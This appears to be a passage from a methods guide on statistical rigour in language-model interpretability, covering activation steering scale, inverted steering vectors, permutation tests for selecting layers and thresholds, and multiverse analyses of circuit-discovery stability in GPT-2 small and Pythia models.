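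The direction of steering matters as well as the distance. Researchers often picture natural activations as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, within the larger space of possible activations. A mathematical model of steering in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that outputs become less reliable as a vector moves activations away from this surface, and that reliability falls more slowly if the vector runs along the surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight and curved paths on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Curved paths fitted to natural activations moved the answers through the days in order, while straight paths produced less natural outputs. An analyst who finds a sign reversal on a straight path could repeat the test on a curved path that stays near the surface. If the reversal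 disappears, the straight path probably caused it.

### Steering at natural scale

A stable region over steering strength may lie entirely outside the model's normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how large an effective steering vector is compared with the change the model makes by itself. They gave Qwen ten worked examples of changing verbs to the past tense, and Llama ten of translating English into Spanish, with the answers either correctly paired or shuffled. Steering was meant to restore the task after shuffling.

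The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and the shuffled prompts. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues then compared several interventions on 64 new prompts per model. On their scale, a score of 1 is the improvement from copying the correct prompt's final-token activation into the chosen layer and every later one.

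| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the vector at its natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the vector at its full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full-size vector worked, but the model's own activation and a vector of natural size had little effect at that layer. This supports the claim that the vector can control the answer, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that steering recreates the state the model normally reaches there.

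In Llama, the four comparison vectors, which had the same length as the task vector, scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect was specific to the task vector. In Qwen, three vectors of the same length as the task vector, built from prompts or from another task, scored between 0.612 and 0.665, above the task vector's 0.544, while a random vector of that length scored 0.175. Comparing Qwen's task vector with only the random vector would have made its effect look more specific than it was.

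Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the factors of 77 and 26 are not typical of steering. But an analyst can easily reuse the method by dividing each strength on her grid by the length of the natural change and marking the column where the ratio is 1. If the stable region starts at a ratio of 20, it is evidence about control, and she needs other evidence for a claim about the model's normal computation.

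### A reversal can be real

A sign change can be a real effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) studied steering vectors built from differences of averages. For some attention heads, adding the vector for a concept reliably made that concept less common in the model's answers, and subtracting it made the concept more common.

The experiments covered five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each head that detected a concept well, the researchers tried more than 40 steering strengths between −200 and 200. On multiple-choice questions, they discarded a strength if it produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model, or if over 80% of the answers were the same option. For free text, they discarded a strength if more than 5% of the responses were degraded.

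The reversals held over the remaining strengths. Torop and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between strength and the concept's score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with strength and −1 if it always falls. One head in Qwen distinguished texts about seeking wealth from other texts with an AUROC of 0.97, yet its correlation under steering was −1. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain such a pattern, because subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, and the effect is present at strengths that leave the answers intact.

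The researchers also checked whether their strongest results were artifacts of selection. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest normal ones using one set of questions, then measured them again on another. Many of the inverted vectors kept a strong negative correlation. Because the researchers searched for the strongest cases, the study shows that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are.

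Torop and colleagues also checked how steering one head changed the concept's signal in later heads. They did this before the model wrote anything, so the measurement did not depend on the answers. Inverted vectors usually weakened the signal and normal ones strengthened it, and the sign of the change correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors as inverted or normal. Using this sign to decide which heads to flip improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

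Compared with these vectors, the reversal on the worked grid has little evidence to support it. It appears only at the largest strength tried, and the effect at half that strength is −0.03. The case for a real reversal would be much better if the analyst extended the grid and found that the effect fell steadily over strengths at which the text stayed coherent.

### When neighbours mislead

A real mechanism can be confined to one place, so an isolated result is not necessarily false. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track a changing state and then edited that state inside the network. In one version of the task, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect on the model's next step. Blocking matched control connections preserved the effect, unblocking the original connection restored it, and the result held on a second set of examples. In a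 closely related version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

An analyst who required neighbouring connections to show the same effect would have rejected the first finding. Neighbouring connections, like neighbouring heads, are unrelated components, so controls and replication are better tests for such claims. Requiring neighbours to agree is more useful for settings that should change the result gradually, such as strength or threshold. Even the effect of a localised mechanism should usually persist under small changes in those settings and in the choice of prompts.

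The opposite error is to trust a wide region whose cells share a flaw. If every cell uses the same 500 prompts, an unrepresentative sample can shift them all in the same direction, so 12 supported cells are much weaker evidence than 12 independent confirmations. A region can also be wide by construction, for example when every circuit in it keeps most of the model's connections.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a shared bias on a much larger scale. They studied distributed alignment search, which learns the part of an activation that best moves the output towards a target answer. As a control, they patched the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning and so measures what the network itself passes on from there. They compared the two at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models.

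Patching the learned part had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the places, or 90%. At one verb in a film review, for example, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, and patching the learned part produced 86%. At 4,300 places, patching the learned part had a significant effect although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region of the sentence. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

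Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. For small changes, the effects of separate parts approximately add up, so if the whole has an effect of 0.1 and the learned part 0.9, the rest must have an effect of about −0.8. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so it favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

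A map of the learned effects alone would contain large connected regions in which neighbouring cells agree because the same objective shaped them all. Patching the whole activation at each cell exposes this bias and takes only a few runs of the model per pair of prompts.

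## Testing whether the best setting is only the luckiest

An analyst who tries many settings and reports the best one will usually overstate the effect, because chance partly determines which setting scores highest. A stable region can also arise by chance if neighbouring settings share prompts and much of their computation. The analyst can check for both problems by testing the chosen setting on new data, or by working out how good the best setting would look if there were no effect.

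### How good the best layer looks by chance

Suppose an analyst patches each of a model's 32 layers in turn, and patching has no true effect at any of them. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 32 such errors averages 2.07 standard errors above zero, so the best layer will show an effect of about +0.10. The chance that at least one layer is significant at the 5% level, in either direction, is 1 − 0.95^32 ≈ 81%. The chance is 56% if the analyst counts only effects in the claimed direction.

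Selection inflates real effects too. If the true effect were 0.10 at every layer, the best layer would show about 0.20.

Correlation between layers reduces both figures. As a simple model, suppose the layers fall into equal-sized groups, with identical results within each group and independent results between groups.

| Independent groups among 32 layers | Average effect at the best layer | Chance that some layer passes |
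|---|---|---|
| 32 | +0.10 | 81% |
| 16 | +0.09 | 56% |
| 8 | +0.07 | 34% |
| 4 | +0.05 | 19% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

Correlation makes false positives rarer but more convincing. Suppose the errors of adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.9, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step. If layer 16 shows +0.15 by chance, layers 15 and 17 will show about +0.135 on average, the layers two steps away +0.12, and those three steps away +0.11. An effect needs to exceed only 0.098 to pass, so the analyst may see a smooth region seven layers wide. These layers agree because they share one chance error, so the other six add little evidence to layer 16's result. To see how much layers share errors, she can correlate the effects of individual prompts at one layer with their effects at the next.

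### Circular analysis

Circular analysis, or "double dipping", is using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives an example from neuroscience. A treatment has no overall effect on how often a group of neurons fires. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that was unusually quiet by chance in the first measurement will probably be less quiet in the second.

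An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake if they rank attention heads on 500 prompts and then report the average effect of the top ten on those 500 prompts. The circularity is harder to notice when it builds up slowly. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

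Researchers can legitimately use data to choose a setting. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) point out in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* that doing so lets researchers adapt to differences between experiments and discover effects they did not expect. But it is a mistake to then compute the p-value as if the setting had been chosen in advance.

### Choosing on one dataset and reporting on another

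The simplest remedy is held-out selection:

1. Divide the independent units, such as prompt templates, at random into a selection set and a test set.
2. Run every setting on the selection set and choose one by a rule written beforehand.
3. Run only that setting on the test set.
4. Report the estimate and interval from the test set, whatever they are.

If the analyst in the 32-layer example put half her prompts in each set, the best layer would show about +0.15 in the selection set and about zero in the test set, where it would have only a 5% chance of passing.

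*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much the best setting's score can fall when it is tested on data not used to choose it. Robbani examined how Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, represents demographic groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, Robbani measured how well the distances between groups in the head's activations matched the distances between their real answers in US opinion surveys. For groups defined by age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74, but this fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

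The two ends of these ranges come from different ways of splitting the data. In one, Robbani chose the head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. This removes luck that depends on the wording, but not luck that depends on the groups, which are the same in both sets. In the other, Robbani chose the head on half the groups and scored it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times, which also showed how stable the choice was. For religion and party, head 11.16 was chosen 87 times. For race and religion, no head was chosen more than 22 times, so which head comes out best there is mostly luck.

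Held-out selection controls the error rate for the chosen setting and removes the selection bias from its estimate. It gives no information about the other settings, and it fails if the analyst gets a disappointing result, goes back to the selection set to choose another setting, and tests it on the same test set. Splitting a fixed dataset in half multiplies the standard error by 1.4. Interpretability researchers can often avoid this increase by writing new prompts, so held-out selection is the best default when prompts are easy to produce.

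### The max-statistic permutation test

If the analyst can't get more data, she can estimate how extreme the best setting would be by chance. The max-statistic test does this by randomly reversing the signs of the effects:

1. For each independent unit, measure the difference between the intervention and a control at every setting.
2. At each setting, compute a t-score, which is the average difference divided by its standard error.
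3. Toss a coin for each unit. On tails, reverse the sign of that unit's differences at all settings together.
4. Recompute the t-scores and record the most extreme one.
5. Repeat for every combination of signs, or for at least 1,000 random ones.
6. For each setting, the corrected p-value is the share of recorded scores at least as extreme as its original t-score.

The test assumes that if the intervention does nothing, a unit's difference is as likely to be +x as −x. A score that can't be negative, such as KL divergence, breaks this assumption unless the analyst first subtracts the control's score. Reversing the sign of a unit's difference at all settings together preserves the correlation between settings, so the correction is milder when the settings are similar.

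Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, work through an example with three participants and two electrodes, which could equally be three prompts and two layers. The differences are 1.8, 0.9 and 2.0 at one electrode, and 1.7, 0.6 and 1.5 at the other. Three participants give eight combinations of signs. The table shows four of them, and the other four reverse every sign, so they have the opposite t-scores.

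| Signs | t-score, electrode 1 | t-score, electrode 2 | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + (original data) | 4.63 | 3.74 | 4.63 |
| + + − | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| + − + | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| + − − | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.32 |

Only the original data and their mirror image reach 4.63 in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Groppe and colleagues give 0.125, which is the one-sided value. With three units, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25, however large the effect. Getting it below 0.05 takes at least six units (2/64 ≈ 0.03).

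The correction can be severe. Groppe and colleagues compared two conditions at 5,226 combinations of electrode and time in recordings from eight people. A single comparison would have needed a t-score of 2.36 to be significant, but the max-statistic test required 8.73. With 32 independent layers and many prompts, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.16 standard errors. If one layer has a true effect of 0.15 and the standard error is 0.05, a test of that layer alone would detect the effect 85% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only 44% of the time.

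In return, the analyst may name the individual settings that pass. The chance of any false positive is at most 5%, whether or not other settings have real effects, which statisticians call strong control. This guarantee covers only the settings included in the test, so an analyst who also tried three metrics has to include those too. The test corrects the p-value but not the best setting's estimate, which is still too large. Held-out data are the simplest way to get a better estimate.

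The same approach works with shuffled labels. Robbani shuffled the groups in the survey data 2,000 times and recorded the correlation of the best of the 1,024 heads each time. In 5% of shuffles, that correlation exceeded a threshold between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the pair of attributes. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be weak evidence for a head picked as the best of 1,024. In the real data, the best head exceeded the threshold for all six pairs.

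### Cluster-based permutation

The max-statistic test treats a lone extreme setting and the peak of a broad region alike. Cluster-based permutation instead rewards effects that extend over neighbouring settings:

1. Compute the t-scores and keep those beyond a threshold, for example the one for an uncorrected p-value of 5%.
2. Join neighbouring settings that remain and have the same sign into clusters.
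3. Add up the t-scores in each cluster to get its mass.
4. Reverse signs at random as before, form clusters each time, and record the largest mass.
5. For each cluster, the corrected p-value is the share of recorded masses at least as large as its own.

On the grid of layers and steering strengths in the previous section, the 12-cell region has a mass of 45. The isolated cell at layer 24 has a mass of 3.8, less than the combined mass of two adjacent cells that barely pass the threshold. If the cells were independent, that isolated cell, the isolated reversal and only seven of the region's 12 cells would pass the max-statistic test. The cluster test also guards against mistaking the seven-layer region, which arose from one lucky error, for a real effect. Random sign reversals preserve the correlation between layers, so they also produce wide clusters by chance, and a real cluster has to exceed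 those in mass.

The threshold for joining a cluster is another analyst choice. With a threshold of 2.36, Groppe and colleagues found one huge cluster that merged two distinct brain responses. The test missed a third response, which had t-scores beyond −8 but covered a small area. With a threshold of 5.41, they found four smaller clusters, which included the third response. The analyst should therefore set the threshold in advance and expect the test to miss effects confined to one or two settings.

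A significant cluster is evidence of an effect somewhere in the tested range, but it does not establish that any particular setting in the cluster has an effect, or where the effect starts and stops. The test's guarantee against false positives, called weak control, holds only if no setting has an effect. If layers 14 to 18 have a real effect, for example, noise at layers 12 and 13 can join their cluster, and the test does not limit how often this happens.

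*Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data* (Sassenhagen and Draschkow, 2019) criticises brain researchers for using cluster tests to claim when an effect begins or ends. *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a help page for the brain-analysis toolbox FieldTrip, explains that a cluster's extent depends on the noise in the data and on the joining threshold. So an interpretability researcher could write that "steering had an effect within layers 8 to 24, most clearly around layer 16", but not that "the effect begins at layer 12". If the edges matter, she can use the max-statistic test to claim that the effect is present at least at the layers that pass.

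### Scoring a run of thresholds

Brain-network researchers face a choice much like the threshold in circuit discovery. They estimate the connections between brain regions from scans, delete the weak ones, and measure the network that remains. Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, proposed multi-threshold permutation correction, which scores a run of consecutive thresholds instead of one:

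1. At every threshold, compute a statistic that compares the two groups, such as a t-score.
2. Shuffle the group labels, recompute the statistic at every threshold, and record the largest value. Repeat at least 500 to 1,000 times.
3. Take the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. This is the critical value.
4. Find each run of thresholds where the real statistic exceeds the critical value, and compute the area under the curve for that run.
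5. Compute such areas in the shuffled data too. Their mean is the critical area.
6. Accept the result if its area exceeds the critical area.

Drakesmith and colleagues used this method to compare 37 people with brain injuries and 27 healthy people at thresholds from 0 to 50.

| Network measure | Thresholds beyond the critical value | Area | Critical area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global efficiency (how short the paths between regions are) | 0 to 26 | 476.8 | 191.9 | Accepted |
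| Small-worldness (local clustering relative to path length) | All | 2,985.3 | 240.5 | Accepted |
| Clustering (how tightly neighbouring regions connect) | 20 and above | 364.1 | 760.3 | Rejected |
| Betweenness (how often shortest paths cross a region) | None | None | None | Rejected |

The best t-score for clustering was 2.18, above the critical value of 1.76, so a max-statistic test would have accepted the result. The multi-threshold method rejected it because the run's area was too small.

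The critical value sets the 5% limit on false positives. The critical area is a mean, not a value that only 5% of chance results exceed, so passing it is not a 5% test by itself. Requiring results to pass it as well makes the method stricter, so a real effect in a narrow range of thresholds may fail.

A simpler alternative is to average each person's network measure over all thresholds and run one test, but this can hide an effect that appears at only some thresholds. Drakesmith and colleagues artificially weakened the connections between the brain's hemispheres in half of 248 scans. Multi-threshold correction detected the change in global efficiency once the weakening was moderate, while averaging missed it at every level.

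An analyst could use the method on circuits by comparing a circuit measure between two types of prompt and shuffling which prompts belong to which type. She would have to repeat the circuit search for every shuffle unless she had stored each prompt's scores. The method also assumes that a threshold affects both types of prompt in the same way. If the same threshold leaves 200 connections for one type and 900 for the other, comparing circuits of equal size is better.

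### Testing all specifications together

Analysts who run a multiverse often count how many specifications agree, but that count is hard to interpret because all the specifications use the same data. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a joint test for this purpose:

1. Run every specification on the real data and summarise the results in one number, such as the median effect or the share that are significant in the majority's direction.
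2. Shuffle the variable that the experimenter assigned at random, so that any true effect disappears.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same summary.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

They applied the test to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and to an experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs under different names.

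| Claim | Predicted direction | Significant in that direction | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) | p = 0.46 |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer calls from employers | 90 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) | p < 0.002 |
| Distinctively Black names benefit less from a better CV | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) | p = 0.03 |

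Almost 99% of the hurricane specifications pointed in the predicted direction, but this agreement had a p-value of 0.16, because specifications that share data usually share a direction even when there is no effect. Even unanimous agreement on direction was not significant for the calls from employers, where the evidence came from the size and significance of the effects. The conclusion about the benefit of a better CV depends on which summary the analyst uses, so she has to choose it in advance.

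The analyst can swap the intervention and control labels at random within each prompt. This requires no new model runs if the specifications only reprocess stored results.

The joint test controls the chance of declaring an effect when no specification has one. A significant result does not identify which specifications have an effect, and a flaw shared by all of them can still produce it. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) presents a method that identifies them. It reverses signs jointly across specifications, much as the max-statistic test does across layers, and gives each specification a corrected p-value. The analyst can therefore choose a specification after seeing the results and still have a valid test. For clustered data, the method first reduces each cluster to a single estimate, so an analyst with 40 templates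 would reverse the signs of 40 numbers. The guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonably large number of clusters.

### Thirty-two layers in a study of demographic identity

Robbani also tested whether Mistral-7B uses its information about demographic groups when it answers survey questions. In each test, the model received a question and one group's identity. Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the tokens that state the identity, with the outputs the model produced for another group. The score was how far the model's predicted answers moved towards the other group's real answers, compared with making the same replacement at a random layer. Robbani repeated this at all 32 layers for six pairs of attributes, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions for each.

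The 20 questions for each pair of groups are not independent, so Robbani averaged their results and applied the max-statistic test to the 12 averages. The test covered all 2^12 = 4,096 ways to assign signs to the averages, and each sign reversal applied to all 32 layers together. The table compares this test with one that treats all 240 combinations of group pair and question as independent, and with one that tests only layer 11, which Robbani had chosen before the sweep.

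| Attributes | 240 units: best layer and corrected p | 12 units: best layer and corrected p | 12 units: layer 11 only, uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 (0.0005) | 11 (0.066) | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 (0.0005) | 8 (0.12) | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 (0.015) | 14 (0.27) | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 (0.036) | 8 (0.21) | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 (0.14) | 15 (0.82) | 0.23 |
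| Race and party | 14 (0.18) | 4 (0.52) | 0.11 |

Treating the questions as independent would have produced four significant results, even with the correction for 32 layers. When the 12 pairs of groups are treated as the independent units instead, no result is significant, and the best layer changes for four of the six pairs of attributes. So correcting for selection is not enough if the analyst treats the wrong unit as independent. Robbani concludes that a follow-up needs more pairs of groups rather than more questions.

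For race and ideology, the same layer 11 data give p = 0.0020 if the analyst chose that layer beforehand and p = 0.066 if she picked it as the best of 32. Correcting for 32 independent tests would raise 0.0020 to 1 − 0.998^32 ≈ 0.062, so the layers behaved almost as if they were independent. A likely reason is that Robbani patched each layer's own heads and not the shared residual stream.

The appropriate p-value depends on how Robbani chose layer 11. That layer contains head 11.16, which had stood out in the earlier comparison of activations with survey answers. The comparison didn't measure the effect of patching, so the head could not have stood out because of a lucky patching result. The smaller p-value is therefore reasonable, and it remains significant after a further correction for the 12 tests that Robbani ran at fixed layers (0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042). Robbani acknowledges that a preregistered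 replication has not yet been done.

Robbani singled out layer 1 only after sweeping three pairs of attributes, because of its result for race and religion. Testing layer 1 alone on those data gives p = 0.016, but Robbani warns that this value is not free of selection. For the three pairs added later, layer 1 was fixed in advance, and the p-values were 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77. None passes the correction for 12 tests, so Robbani treats a special role for layer 1 as a hypothesis to test in another model.

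## What full grids of defensible settings have found

An analyst who runs every defensible combination of settings has to work out how far the results agree and what any disagreement means. She doesn't have to correct for luck in choosing the best result, because she doesn't choose one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale ran such a grid for circuits in GPT-2 small and found that most pairs of specifications led to different claims. Makou and colleagues found that circuits can differ in structure and still do the same job. The two studies varied different things and measured function in different ways, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict.

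### Seven choices behind one claim

Mahale was concerned with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. A circuit is an obvious way to describe that logic, but the document is of little use if a second competent analyst with the same model and software would produce an incompatible description.

The grid crossed seven choices.

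| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Discovery method | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five ablation methods that use corrupted prompts |
| Metric | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

This takes 7 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 2 × 5 = 1,540 circuit searches after removing duplicates for the two ablation methods that ignore corrupted prompts. Combining these searches with the metrics and thresholds gives the planned 18,480 specifications. A bug in the software library crashed all 220 searches for one discovery method. Mahale left the bug in place because the library was itself under test, so 15,840 specifications remained. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

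A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers it mainly lies in (early, middle or late) and how many components it includes (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale published the program with the analysis plan and did not use a language model for this step because it would have added variation of its own.

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims:

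F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where n_c is the number of specifications that give claim c and N is the total. If ten specifications split six to four, 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so F = 48/90, or 53%. With nine possible claims, the rate can't go much above 1 − 1/9 = 89%.

The actual flip rate was 73.2%, with an interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The interval reflects only variation within this grid, so it doesn't indicate what rate another model or list of choices would give. The claims were distributed as follows.

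| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", comes from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", comes from 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other about where the same model does the same task. Nine other ways of drawing the boundaries between size classes gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the choice of boundaries does not explain the disagreement. With size dropped from the claim, the flip rate was still 57.3%.

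### Standardising one choice

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by prescribing one setting for everybody. To see how much this would help, Mahale counted only the pairs of specifications that share a value of the choice in question:

F within = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1),

where g runs over the values of that choice, n_g is the number of specifications with value g, and n_gc is the number of those that give claim c.

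| Choice standardised | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Prescribing the metric lowers the flip rate most, but pairs of settings would still disagree more than half the time. The table also shows why a sensitivity analysis has to measure the outcome that the claim is about. The interaction between ablation method and corruption accounts for most of the variance in log circuit size, and the metric accounts for only 0.7%. A standards body that based its choice on circuit size would therefore standardise the ablation method, which would lower the flip rate by three percentage points.

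### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale proposes a test that a regulator could apply without deciding which settings are correct. The provider lists the defensible specifications with a citation for each value, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and computes the share of specifications that give the commonest claim. The claim passes at tolerance α if

share of the commonest claim ≥ 1 − α.

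The provider also reports the flip rate, the share of specifications that produced no claim, and a breakdown of any pooled figure. Mahale's plan listed tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The 41.1% share is below all three thresholds. The simplest claim in the study, which has only two possible versions, reaches 72.9% and also falls below all three.

The rule is easy to apply and makes providers disclose their alternatives, but it has gaps. At the loosest tolerance, a claim passes if 80% of settings agree with it and 20% don't. About 32% of pairs of settings then disagree with each other, yet the same plan treated any flip rate above 20% as instability. A provider could also raise the share of settings that agree by listing many near-duplicates of them.

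A more serious gap is that the rule treats agreement forced by the method as evidence. Every circuit with 10,000 connections in the study led to the same claim, so a provider who filed only circuits of that size would score 100% and pass at any tolerance. Random circuits of that size would pass too. Requiring the share to exceed that of random circuits of the same size would close this gap.

### How circuit size distorts the pooled figures

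Circuit size resulted from the seven choices, because each specification kept as many connections as its metric and threshold required. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same size. Over all sizes combined, the discovered circuits looked worse, with a flip rate of 73.2% against 67.7% for the random ones, but the results were different when broken down by size.

| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
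|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs. A random circuit with 1,000 connections touches all of them, so it always leads to the same claim. About 45% of the specifications have circuits at least that large, which makes the random set look stable for a reason unrelated to the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones, so the search does find something, though not consistently.

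Size also inflates the headline figure. Three fifths of the surviving specifications have either 10 or 10,000 connections, the smallest and largest sizes tried. About 18% of all pairs contain one of each, and these pairs must disagree because size is part of the claim.

The contradiction between early and late layers also shrinks without the circuits that have 10,000 connections, 31% of the model's total. All 2,067 of these circuits led to the same claim, which must be "early layers, distributed", since no other claim about large circuits is common enough. Of the remaining claims, 60% name late layers, 28% early layers and 12% middle layers. They are still far from agreement, but the nearly even split came largely from mixing very large circuits with small ones.

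Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, so that only the layers could differ. The flip rate was then 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%), above the plan's 20% limit. This figure is too low, because 40% of the equal-sized pairs come from the two largest sizes, where all circuits agree. Without those sizes, the table above gives a flip rate of about 45% for discovered circuits, well above 27% and well below 73%, and about 70% for random ones.

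The low pooled overlap between circuits also partly reflects differences in their size. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections (the Jaccard index), but a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an index of only 10/10,000 = 0.1%.

Circuit size also distorted the comparison between claims and behaviour. Pairs of circuits gave different claims 73% of the time, but one circuit was right and the other wrong on only 40% of examples, so claims seemed to vary much more than behaviour. The plan required a gap of at least 10 percentage points. When circuits of the same size were compared, the gap fell short of this at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five of those six. Mahale reports these breakdowns beside the pooled results and warns that any multiverse analysis can have the same problem if its specifications select objects of different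 sizes.

### Discarded specifications and the missing second model

The 52.3% of specifications that produced no circuit were not a random half.

| Metric | Specifications kept, of 3,960 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit hurts) | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 877 | 77.9% |

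Comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, so the pooled flip rate mostly describes circuits selected by that metric and comparisons with them. Mahale knew about the imbalance from a small trial and disclosed it before finalizing the plan. A reader could reasonably count "no circuit" as a separate outcome, since an analyst who chose those settings would have had no circuit to report. That would make it the most common outcome, at 52%, and raise the flip rate to about 67%.

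The results cover one model and one task. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered but not yet run a second grid of 924 circuit searches on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture. That replication would show whether the instability is specific to GPT-2 small. It would reveal little about larger models, because Pythia-160m also has 12 layers with 12 heads each. That gives it the same number of components, 156, so large circuits would probably have to overlap there too.

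### Circuits that differ but transfer

Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and changed the input. In their main task, the model had to copy from a repeated sequence of random words. If each letter stands for a word, the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, plus a control mixture. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so a difference between circuits can't come from a difference in the task. They ran ACDC 75 times, once for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five word sets and three samples per set.

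The circuits differed, and more so in larger models. In the largest, two circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for two circuits from separate samples of the same band. Word frequency had a detectable effect in every model, but most of the difference between circuits appeared even when frequency stayed the same.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five word sets. They added the connections that had appeared in only one set and measured how much accuracy rose on that set and on the others:

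transfer efficiency = average gain on the other word sets / gain on the original set.

In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the original set and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest ratio, 81%. Connections that served only rare words would give a ratio near zero.

The connections found in all five word sets recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Keeping every connection found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% in all models above 70 million parameters. Requiring connections to appear in all five sets had hidden most of what the circuits shared, probably because several routes can do the same job and each search keeps a different selection of them.

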